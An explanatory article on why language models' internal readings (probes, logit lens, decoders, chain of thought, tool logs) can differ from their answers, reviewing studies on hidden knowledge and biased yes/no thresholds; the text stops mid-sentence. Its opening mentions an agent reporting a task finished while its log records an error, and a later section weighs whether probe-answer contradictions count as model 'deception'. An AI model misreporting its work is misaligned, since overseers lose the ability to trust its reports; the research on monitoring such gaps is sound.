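# Why an AI system's debug readings can differ from what it says

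## What a debug interface shows and what an output shows

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Most people see only its output, meaning the words, speech or actions it delivers to a user or to its surroundings. Engineers and researchers can also read the scores it gave to words it did not choose, train a small classifier on its internal numbers, translate those numbers into sentences, or log the programs it ran. These readings sometimes disagree with the output. A model may answer yes to a question while a classifier applied to its internal numbers indicates that the answer is no. An agent, a model that acts through software tools, may report that it finished a task when the log records an error.

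The term "debug interface" comes from ordinary programming and has no fixed technical meaning for these routes. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) defines a debugger as interactive software that holds the current state of a program and takes commands that control its execution. A programmer can stop the program at a given line and look up the value of a variable. *LM-Debugger* (2022) applied the word to language models. The tool displays how a small model, GPT-2, builds its prediction layer by layer, and a user can shift the prediction by changing vectors inside the network. The comparison is limited because the numbers inside a neural network don't have names and meanings given by a programmer, as variables do, so every reading of them involves an interpretation that may be wrong.

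A debug interface, broadly defined, is any means of observing a system other than its ordinary output. It includes readings of internal state and records of activity, such as a list of the tools an agent called. Each of these observations is called a debug reading. Telemetry is the set of debug readings that a running system records continuously.

### From a question to an answer

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) uses the example question "Is Sting a police officer?" The correct answer is no, because Sting is a singer who was once in the band The Police.

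A model first splits the question into tokens, each of which can be a whole word or a piece of one. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool that lets non-experts inspect a model's workings. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information only from earlier positions in the text, and another, the multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately.

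An activation is the vector at one layer and one position. The activations at one position across all layers form the residual stream, a running state that every layer reads from and writes to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of which internal states a model can put into words, describes this state as encoding little more than the current token's identity at the first layer and the prediction of the next token by the last.

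To extract that prediction, the model multiplies the final activation h by a fixed matrix W, the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of scores, one logit per token:

z = W h

A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

In the Sting example, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, "no" 0.20 and "he" 0.02. The margin is the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no". Softmax turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities, so the margin here is the natural logarithm of 0.70/0.20, or about 1.25 in favour of "yes". *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) writes the margin as the product of the final activation and a single vector, the difference between the rows of W for "yes" and "no". If the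 software allows only those two answers and takes the higher-scoring one, the final activation affects the answer only through the margin.

The software that runs the model still has to pick a token. Greedy decoding takes the one with the highest score, here "yes". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so about one run in five would begin with "no" from the same internal state. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The output may be text, speech, or a command to another program. Speech has properties that the words do not capture. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) reports better handling of silence, noise and interruptions in GPT-Realtime-2.1, a model for live voice applications.

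### What each reading measures

The log-probability, the logarithm of a token's probability, is the debug reading closest to the output. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived guide for developers, describes an option that returns it for every output token, along with those of a few likely alternatives. It measures how strongly the model favours a token as the next one in a particular text, which is different from how likely a statement is to be true. The probability of one answer may also be spread over several tokens, such as "Yes", "yes" and "YES".

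Further in, the logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to an activation from an intermediate layer ℓ. In the notation of *LLM Microscope* (2025), slightly simplified, the scores are

z(ℓ) = W h(ℓ)

and they approximate what the model would predict if the later layers added nothing. Lincroft and colleagues show the activation at the word "Tower", in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, at layer 20: the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. They also ran a workshop in which thirteen philosophy students tried the method. One student entered the pairs man and woman, king and queen, actor and actress, and then "pilot". The word "steward" ranked high in several intermediate layers before the last layer settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was unsure what general conclusion this allowed, with reason. Later layers can overwrite a word that ranks high early on, and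 information on which the model relies may never appear among the top-ranked words.

The method also assumes that intermediate layers use the same coding as the last one, which is doubtful. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-ranked word was often just the input token. That paper introduced the tuned lens, which first learns a correction for each layer. The Jacobian lens, a more recent refinement, lists the words that an activation tends, on average, to make a model output now or later.

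A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's activations. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. For the Sting question, the probe receives the activation that the model computes for the question together with the proposed answer "yes", and it outputs a probability of 0.1 that this answer is correct. Researchers often score a probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Villuri and colleagues report 0.96 for a probe on a model that answered YES to every question. Because AUC measures only ranking, a probe with a high AUC can still misclassify many cases if its cut-off is in the wrong place.

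A probe finds only the property its trainer chose, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, without anyone choosing them in advance. It rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few features, and the reading is the list of active features and their strengths. A person or another model must then work out what each feature stands for, typically from the texts that activate it most. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this step is sometimes difficult and that the dictionary has unpredictable gaps in what it covers.

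Text decoders produce sentences instead of a list. The method in *Activation Oracles* (2025) inserts activations from one model into placeholder positions in the prompt of a second model, which then answers questions about them. Natural language autoencoders, the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, use one model to describe an activation and another to try to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for a small squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions. The trained pairs recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. A good reconstruction does not guarantee that every sentence of the description is true, and some descriptions contain confabulations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that the method generates hundreds of tokens per activation,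 which makes it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript.

The chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, can be both an output and a debug reading. The model produces it token by token like any other text, and it becomes a debug reading when an observer treats it as a record of the computation. This is partly justified because a single run of the model passes through a fixed number of layers. If a task needs more steps than that, the model has to write intermediate results into the text for later runs to use. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore treats written reasoning on sufficiently difficult tasks as a necessary part of the computation. It proposes measuring the text's legibility, whether a reader can follow it, and its coverage, whether it includes the steps that lead to the answer. Written reasoning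 can lack either property, and the argument that it is necessary doesn't apply to easy tasks, which may need only one run.

Tool logs contain no internal state. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for telemetry, defines a record for each tool call an agent makes, with the tool's name, a call identifier and, if the call failed, the type of error. The standard leaves out the arguments and results, which may contain sensitive information, unless the developer opts in. A default log can therefore show that an agent ran a flight-search tool without error, but not what it searched for or what came back.

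| Reading | What it measures | Access required | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | How strongly the model favours a token as the next one | An API that returns scores, or the model itself | Taking the score for the chance that a statement is true |
| Logit lens | Which tokens an intermediate activation would favour if computation stopped there | Activations and the unembedding matrix | Taking an early candidate for a decision |
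| Probe | Whether a chosen property is predictable from an activation | Activations and labelled examples | Taking a property that goes along with the label for the property itself |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Which learned directions are active, and how strongly | Activations and a trained autoencoder | A wrong or too narrow name for the feature |
| Decoded description | What a second model writes about an activation | Activations and a trained decoder | Fluent detail with no basis in the activation |
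| Chain of thought | What the model wrote on the way to its answer | The reasoning text, where the provider releases it | Taking the text for the complete computation |
| Tool log | Which actions the software recorded | The logs of the system that ran the agent | Missing content, such as arguments and results |

An observer with more access to a model's computation can learn more from it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes and asked for a one-word reply on whether a certain object was present. They then trained probes on different stages of the computation. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the best layer recovered the object's colour 85 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was 14 per cent with only the logits of "yes" and "no", and 84 per cent with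 the 30 to 40 highest logits. It was between 37 and 48 per cent when they imitated a commercial API that reveals only the top 20 scores for each reply. The logits therefore still contain much of the information that the one-word answer omits, and an ordinary customer can recover some of it.

### Changing the internal state

All the readings above leave the model as it is. Two other techniques alter an activation and observe what happens to the output.

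Steering adds a chosen direction to an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". Their text decoder's output suggested that the model was already preparing this rhyme at the end of the first line. They rewrote the decoded description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at that point. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the intervention worked only about half the time and some of the resulting lines were odd.

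Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with one from another run. Lincroft and colleagues use two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". They then run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the change in this context. If the answer stays "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere. Researchers normally repeat the test across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts, since a single successful patch is weak evidence about the model in general.

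### Containing, using and reporting

Statements about what a model "knows" often run together three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

A state contains a piece of information if some observer can predict that information from it, and probes test whether this is possible. For a yes-or-no property, Villuri and colleagues say that a model "knows" the property at a given layer to the degree that a linear classifier can predict it from the activations there, and "expresses" it to the degree that it can be predicted from the answers. They measure both with AUC. A model can easily know something in this sense. The probes of Fedzechkina and colleagues also recovered features of background objects that none of the questions concerned. This is unsurprising, since the network's layers add to a running state and seldom need to erase anything.

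Whether the model uses the information is a causal question. Liu and colleagues caution that a probe's success or failure does not show whether the model relies on the property. Patching and steering give better evidence, but they also have limits. Patching copies the whole activation, so it does not identify which part of the vector caused the effect. Steering shows that adding a direction can change the output, but not that the model depends on that direction in normal operation.

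A model can report information if it gives it correctly when asked. *Verbalizable Representations* finds that the model can report only a small part of its internal state in this way. This ability differs from that of a decoder trained on the model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses a separate term, "AO-verbalizability", for a decoder's ability to turn represented information into the right answer. Information may be present in the activations even if the decoder doesn't mention it.

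### Why a disagreement does not show lying

A probe that contradicts a model's answer doesn't by itself show that the model is lying, though several earlier papers had described the mismatch in such terms. Liu and colleagues examined these disagreements in 2023 using GPT2-XL and GPT-J, text predictors from 2019 and 2021. Their figures are now out of date, and they expected later models to show more complex relations between internal state and text, but their classification of disagreements is still useful.

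One study compared two ways of getting an answer out of a model. Querying uses the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, while probing applies a linear classifier to its final activation. For GPT-J, the two methods were almost level on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from web searches, with querying 61.8 per cent correct and probing 62.5. Probing did better on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, by 88.6 per cent to 84.1, and on CREAK, a set of true and false factual claims, by 71.0 per cent to 50.4.

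The paper sorts the cases by how much probability each method gave to the correct answer, with cuts at one third and two thirds, and distinguishes three classes of disagreement:

- Model confabulation, in a narrower sense than usual: the model gives a confident wrong answer and the probe is uncertain.
- Heterogeneity: probes do better on some inputs and queries on others, so that one method is often unsure where the other is right.
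- "Deception", which the paper keeps in quotation marks: the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong.

The Sting question's numbers put it in the "deception" category. But an association between the words "Sting" and "police" could produce the same numbers without any intent to deceive, if it were strong enough to override better information elsewhere in the network. Liu and colleagues say that they took the label from earlier work and make no claim about intent. In their view, a confident contradiction is necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another.

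Such contradictions were also rare. On BoolQ and SciQ, queries were right and probes wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Much of the probes' advantage came from calibration, the match between how confident an answer is and how often it is right. A weighted average of the two methods, with the weight chosen on separate examples, beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons and brought GPT-J to 90.5 per cent on SciQ. If the output were just a falsified version of what the probe reads, including it in the average should not have helped.

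The comparison was also uneven, because the probes were trained on many labelled examples and the queries used none. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on correct question-answer pairs, its answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. A good part of the apparent gap between internal state and answer may therefore have arisen because the model had not been trained on the task. Only CREAK produced a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors on it. GPT-J's direct answers on CREAK were no better than chance, and Liu and colleagues thought a better-worded prompt was most likely to have changed the result on that dataset.

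## How the step from internal state to answer loses information

GPT-J's answers on CREAK were no better than guesses, although a probe on the final activation did much better. The information was lost between that activation and the answer, but comparing the two scores could not show where. Villuri and colleagues therefore measured one judgement in the activations of a middle layer, in the logits of the two permitted answers, and in the answer itself. In their main experiment, most of the loss occurred at the last step, where the software turns a number into a word.

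### A model that always answers YES

The task is to judge whether a candidate conclusion follows from the premises in the prompt. The only permitted replies are YES and NO. The 600 arguments follow 30 patterns of deduction in 20 subject areas. Each argument appears once with its true conclusion and once with a foil, a version with a single change in meaning that stops it from following. Most foils reverse a statement, while others swap two names or two parts of the sentence.

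Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES in all 1,200 trials and so got exactly half right. It also answered YES to 503 further foils generated with fixed rules, and listing the options in the other order did not change its answers. Judged by its answers, the model could not tell a valid conclusion from an invalid one.

A linear probe on layer 18 could recover the judgement with an AUC of 0.964. The researchers tested the probe on each of the 30 patterns after training it on the other 29, so it could not succeed by memorising the form of an argument. It classified 89.8 per cent of the trials correctly. The AUC was at most 0.60 through layer 4 and levelled off at about 0.95 by layer 16, which suggests that the model computes the judgement as the input passes through the network.

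The judgement is only partly logical. A false conclusion can sound odd even to someone who has not seen the premises, and a probe still reached 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises from the input. Negated sentences were particularly easy to spot without the premises. The most useful foils here keep the same words but swap the roles of two things in the sentence. On those, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The model does seem to compare the candidate with the premises, but a good deal of the headline figure of 0.964 reflects how plausible the candidates sound on their own.

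### The threshold

In this task, the margin is

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

When the model can choose only between these two answers, it replies YES if m is above 0 and NO if m is below 0. Computing this margin requires no probe or training, and in Qwen3-0.6B it had an AUC of 0.887. Most of the judgement therefore reached the model's output scores. But all 1,200 margins were positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above 0, so the model answered YES regardless of the conclusion.

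An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model's margins average 5.5 for valid conclusions and 3.7 for invalid ones, and that both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 0, an invalid conclusion gets the answer NO only if its margin falls 3.7 standard deviations below average, which happens about once in 9,000 cases. The model says YES nearly always and is right half the time. Now put the threshold at 4.6, halfway between the two averages. Each group's average is 0.9 standard deviations from the threshold, on the correct side, and the share of a bell curve on that side is

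Φ(0.9) ≈ 0.82

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy rises to about 82 per cent and nothing inside the model has changed. The AUC is about 0.90 in both cases, since moving a threshold does not affect which of two margins is larger.

The probabilities in this example would also mislead a casual reader. A margin of 3.7 corresponds to a 97.6 per cent probability of YES, and a margin of 5.5 to 99.6 per cent. Both look nearly certain, but the small difference between them contains almost all the information the model provides about the question.

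Villuri and colleagues point out that no step between the final activation and the answer can add information about validity. For the answer to be informative, the model must read its final activation along a direction that lines up with validity, and the threshold must fall among the margins that occur. Nothing guarantees either condition.

### Repairing the answer with one number

If the threshold is the problem, moving it should be enough. The researchers fitted a single new threshold on 29 of the 30 patterns and tested it on the remaining one, again holding out each pattern in turn. Accuracy rose from 50.0 to 81.0 per cent, with a fitted threshold of about 2.93 logits. They also got 81.0 per cent by setting the threshold at the median margin, which required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid.

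Worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. With four of them, the average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above the threshold to 0.01, and the model answered 81.9 per cent of the trials correctly. The ranking of the trials changed much less, with the AUC rising from 0.880 to 0.893. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from shifting the threshold rather than from the model learning how to check a deduction. Letting the model write out its reasoning first raised accuracy further, to 90.2 per cent. This is higher than any threshold on the original margins achieved and probably reflects additional computation, although the researchers do not settle on a mechanism.

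The correction doesn't carry over well to other prompts, so the offset has to be estimated again for each one. Villuri and colleagues tested five models from three families with different phrasings, answer words and option orders. Across 90 such configurations, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance however good the ranking was. Estimating the offset from prompts with meaningless placeholder content, a method earlier researchers had used for similar biases, brought accuracy to only 55.9 per cent. In another 30 configurations, which used arbitrary letters as answers, some larger models ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, which no threshold can correct.

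Larger models in the same family had well-placed thresholds on the original prompt. When the software allowed only YES or NO, the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters were right 92.3 and 94.3 per cent of the time. When they could write freely, the 4-billion version was right 93.2 per cent of the time and the 8-billion version only 84.8 per cent, because 113 of the larger model's 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO, which the scoring counted as wrong. Reading the larger model's margin with one fitted threshold gave 94.2 per cent. An evaluator who saw only the accuracy of the free responses might have concluded that the larger model was worse at logic.

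Biased answers occur in larger models as well as small ones. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current models, including reasoning models, can lean extremely towards one answer, and that the direction depends on the model. Some lean towards "no". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), rewording a neutral choice between A and B as a yes-or-no question increased the English answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 per cent, and models favoured "no" even where it meant agreement. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes that a one-word reply combines the verdict, the word itself and the word's position in the list of options. In its 1.35 million trials across ten frontier models, the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the word or its position. These studies examined answers, so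 they can't establish how much correct information each model held internally when its answers were biased.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues compare the AUC of the margin with the AUC of a probe to distinguish three possible causes of an uninformative answer.

| Regime | Margin | Probe | What could improve the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High AUC | High AUC | A new threshold, or a prompt that moves the margins |
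| Concealed | AUC near 0.5 | High AUC | A method with access to the internal state |
| Absent | Low AUC | About equally low | Neither of these |

A model can fall between miscalibration and concealment. Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated on the logic task, but its probe beat its margin by 0.076, so a small part of the judgement was also concealed. This difference shrank to 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.008 in the 8-billion one. The probe still had some practical value, recovering the right verdict on 63.4 per cent of the 82 trials that the 4-billion model got wrong.

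The comparison would be uninformative if probes found hidden knowledge in every task. To check this, the researchers built a second task in which the candidate answer contains no clues about whether it is correct. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes moves such as three units left and two up, and the candidate gives its final position. The false positions are the true endpoints of other paths with a similar number of moves. A probe that received only the candidate scored exactly 0.500.

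Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to everything. For paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. This fits the regime of absence, since the model's internal state apparently no longer tracked the ant's position, although a linear probe can miss information in a more complicated form. For paths of two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704. Here the internal state held weak information about the position, and much of it did not reach the output scores, which is the closest the study comes to a case of concealment.

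A rival account puts more weight on concealment. According to *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), the directions in the residual stream that encode the correct option differ from those that determine the model's choice. Across eight benchmarks, the gap between probe and answer grew with their mismatch, and realigning the directions while the model ran improved accuracy. On the logic task, however, the direction that Qwen3-0.6B used to choose its answer separated valid from invalid conclusions 75 per cent as well as the best probe direction, and in the 4-billion-parameter version the two were equally good. The two accounts imply different repairs, but both faults can occur in the same answer, so one account need not explain every model and task.

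### Two losses in the recognition of emotion

Speech models are a good example of this. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) played short recordings to five systems and asked whether the speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. The systems answered with a letter from A to D, and each letter stood for each emotion equally often. The recordings came from two collections of acted speech, CREMA-D with 91 speakers and VESUS with 10, which made ten combinations of system and collection.

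For the single token that contains the answer, the researchers compared four accuracies:

- that of the answer the system actually gave;
- that of the highest of the four option logits;
- that of a fitted rule, which learns new weights and offsets for the differences between those logits;
- that of a linear probe on the complete final activation.

The fitted rule and the probe were trained on some speakers and tested on others. The first two accuracies were nearly identical, so the systems had no trouble with the format. The improvement from the raw logits to the fitted rule is the decision-rule gap, a version of the threshold problem for four options. The further improvement from the fitted rule to the probe is the readout-coverage gap. This gap corresponds to concealment, because no rule using only the four logits can recover the missing information.

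| System, on CREMA-D | Answer given | Fitted rule on the option logits | Probe on the full activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 90.6% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.7% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| Phi-4-MM | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% |

Averaged over all ten combinations, the answers were right 47.4 per cent of the time and the probe 75.2 per cent. The decision rule accounts for about 10 of the 28 points between them and coverage for about 18, which is quite different from the split in the logic task. The split also varies a great deal between systems. Qwen2-Audio loses most at the decision rule on CREMA-D, while Phi-4-MM answers close to chance and would gain little from correcting its logits. The coverage figure calls for some caution because the probe has access to thousands of numbers and the fitted rule to only three. Peng and Nuchged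 treat the coverage gap as a difference in performance and do not claim that it measures the information outside the logits.

They were able to reduce the first loss without using any correct labels. They averaged the probability p(k) that a system gave to each option k over all the recordings, and then added the following offset to the option's logit:

b(k) = −log p(k) + average of log p(j) over the four options j

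The method makes the system less likely to choose an option it favours overall and more likely to choose one it neglects. This improved the actual answers in all ten combinations, by 1.0 to 13.9 percentage points. The method assumes that the four emotions are about equally common in the recordings, which was true here. In a collection of mostly angry speech, it would treat a correct preference for "angry" as a bias.

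Peng and Nuchged used activation patching to test whether the system uses the extra information involved in the second loss. They took two recordings of the same speaker saying the same words with different emotions, and copied part of the activation from one into the run for the other. Replacing the part aligned with the option logits changed the answer 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points more often than a random replacement of the same size did. When they instead replaced directions that lie outside the readout but let a classifier recover the emotion, no combination showed an effect above 2.1 points.

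So a probe may recover the speaker's emotion from directions in the activation that have almost no influence on the reply. The test covered only four of these directions at a time, and the model could still use information that is spread more widely. In one system, these directions moved the option logits towards the copied emotion at an earlier layer, though usually too little to change the answer.

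### Trained probes against prompted answers

A wide gap between a probe and an answer can also arise because the probe was given more help. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models encode what a request would require of an agent. They labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as a calculation, and whether it changes something in the world. "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs only outside information. A request to calculate a tip and add the total to an expense report needs processing and changes a record.

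The researchers trained linear probes on activations from just before the model begins its reply, using 1,600 requests, and tested them on 920 others. They also gave the models a description of the labelling scheme and four examples, and asked them to assign the labels. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probes got all three labels right for 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of the requests, while the models did so for 54.4 to 69.5 per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe got all three labels right and the model did not on 29.6 per cent of the requests, and the reverse was true on 3.6 per cent.

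Choo and colleagues call these representations "structured but silent". However, a simple classifier that counted the words in each request, with no access to a language model, got 83.3 per cent of the requests entirely right, and their best text-only classifier got 86.0 per cent. Llama's own answers scored 68.0 per cent and its probe 94.0. A classifier trained only on the text of the 1,600 requests could therefore close about 18 of the 26 points between them. Only the remaining 8 points are evidence that the model had worked out something beyond what such a classifier could find.

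The labels also depend partly on conventions. "Find a hotel" is labeled as not changing the world, even if the user obviously wants to book a room, because the labels follow the literal verb. A probe can learn such rules from 1,600 examples, while the model has only a written description and four examples. The gap was 1.2 points on whether a request changes the world and 18.5 points on whether it needs outside information. Perhaps the models applied a different definition of needing outside information than the researchers did.

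A harder test, using 220 requests with misleading wording, was more favourable to the probes. One request, for example, asked about a report titled "Current Stock" that already states the number of cables. The probes got all three labels right for 58 to 62 per cent of the requests, against 36 to 39 per cent for the text-only classifiers. The activations therefore contain more than word counts, though the probes are far from reliable when the wording misleads. The researchers acknowledge that probes and prompts have different kinds of access to the model, and that another prompt might have elicited better answers. They also did not compare the logits of the labels, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the probes and the model's answers is a threshold problem and how much is concealed.

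### Why free answers are harder to interpret

A long answer offers many more clues to whether it is correct than a one-word answer does. Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write the conclusion of an argument, then trained probes to predict whether the conclusion was right. They compared these probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness. For one of the models, when two language models judged correctness, the text classifier had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, which a reader can notice without access to activations.

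How the researchers labelled answers also mattered. When they labelled an answer as correct because it shared keywords with the true conclusion, the probe appeared to come much closer to matching the text features, scoring 0.856 against their 0.870. But keyword overlap is a property of the text, so any activation that encodes the text will help to predict it. The stricter judges accepted 5.5 per cent of the answers as correct, compared with 15.7 per cent under the keyword rule. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that the activations contain a hidden judgement about a written answer, unless the researchers have ruled out the visible text as an explanation. These results do not show that no such judgement exists.

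### Facts that a model ranks correctly but does not produce

The best-known measurement of hidden knowledge comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, and it avoids several of these problems. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They then gave every candidate answer a score and calculated

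K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

K is like an AUC for a single question. The external scores use only the model's output probabilities. They include the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct when shown it. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the activations for the question and answer together.

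The researchers give the example "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 in question is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B had these scores:

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
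| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all the others, but it gives none of the six a probability above one half, so the usual cut-off would reject them all.

On average, K was 40 per cent higher in relative terms with the probe than with the best external score. The difference was 14 per cent for Llama, 48 per cent for Mistral and 57 per cent for Gemma, and 12.5 per cent in a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B. Because the results vary so much, the average is a poor guide to what to expect from another model.

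The design has several strengths. Because K compares answers to the same question, a probe can't raise it just by recognising which questions are easy. A single misplaced threshold can't explain the gap either, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. Gekhman and colleagues also kept the people, books and companies in the test out of the probe's training data. They trained classifiers on only the words of the questions and answers, and these scored between 49 and 51 per cent, which is chance, while a probe on Qwen3-32B's activations scored 64 per cent. The probe had evidently not learned the facts from its training set. The language model that judged the answers agreed with human labels in over 99 per cent of cases, although most of those cases were easy.

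The probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, whereas the external scores were used without any training. A common name such as BMW may have a high probability in many contexts, and a rule fitted to the output probabilities could learn to discount that. The speech experiments show that such a rule can recover a substantial part of a gap. By the researchers' definition, hidden knowledge exists only if the internal score beats every possible external score, but they tried only three. They describe their result as a lower bound because a better probe might find more. That is true, but a better external score would reduce the gap, so the 40 per cent could be too high or too low. They also did not test whether the model uses the information that the probe finds.

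Most surprisingly, in 9 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, yet the probe ranked the correct answer first once the researchers had added it. Some of these cases may be luck, particularly where the model produced few distinct wrong answers. They still matter because a common way of improving a model is to sample many answers and select the best, which cannot work if the model never generates the correct one. Taking the most likely token at each step gave 21.2 per cent correct answers, and using the probe to select from the 1,000 samples gave 23.7 per cent. With the missing correct answers added to the samples, the probe would have reached 32.0 per cent.

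Later work also attributes many factual errors to failed recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the strongest encode over 95 per cent of them, but whether they can retrieve a fact depends on how the question is phrased and which way round it asks about a relation. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) proposes a test that needs no access to activations. The researcher supplies the first token of the correct answer and lets the model complete it. As a control, the researcher also supplies the first tokens of incorrect answers of the same type that were equally likely beforehand, because the model might just be completing a familiar name.

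Training can make a correct answer more likely if the model already gives it occasionally. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) did this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some of its outputs. Rewarding the rare samples that happened to be correct led the model to give many of those answers reliably, though the training supplied no new facts. The method would have nothing to reward in the cases where 1,000 samples contained no correct answer.

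## How training changes what a model says and what it represents

The methods that turn a text predictor into an assistant work on the model's outputs. Reinforcement learning, for example, can reward only the answers the model produces. Developers first train a base model to predict text. Post-training then usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and later stages may train it to prefer the better of two answers. At every stage, a formula scores the output, and the training software adjusts the weights, the numbers that define the network, to improve the score.

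The formula sets no target for what an intermediate activation should contain. Take a model that can answer only YES or NO, and a training example whose correct answer is YES. The margin is m = w · h, where h is the final activation and w is the difference between the unembedding rows for the two answers. Supervised fine-tuning reduces the loss

L = −log p(YES)

and the change in h that reduces L fastest is a step along w. A probe reads the same activation along a direction of its own, v. If v is at right angles to w, a step along w can reverse the answer without changing the probe's reading at all.

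Training that changes what a model says usually changes its internal state too, because it adjusts weights, and each weight affects the activations for many inputs. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge while learning to predict text, and post-training mainly teaches it a format and style of response. If so, post-training should leave most of the internal state intact and change how the model turns that state into an answer.

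### Judging whether a human or an AI wrote a text

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this on six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and on their post-trained versions. The models read 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of local newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters, all in German, and judged whether a human or an AI had written each one. Everything needed for the judgment is in the text, so a failure to recall a fact can't explain a wrong answer. The score for each text was the margin between "KI" and "Mensch", the German words for AI and human, averaged over both orders of the options.

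Laubrock converts AUC into a measure from signal detection theory called sensitivity:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

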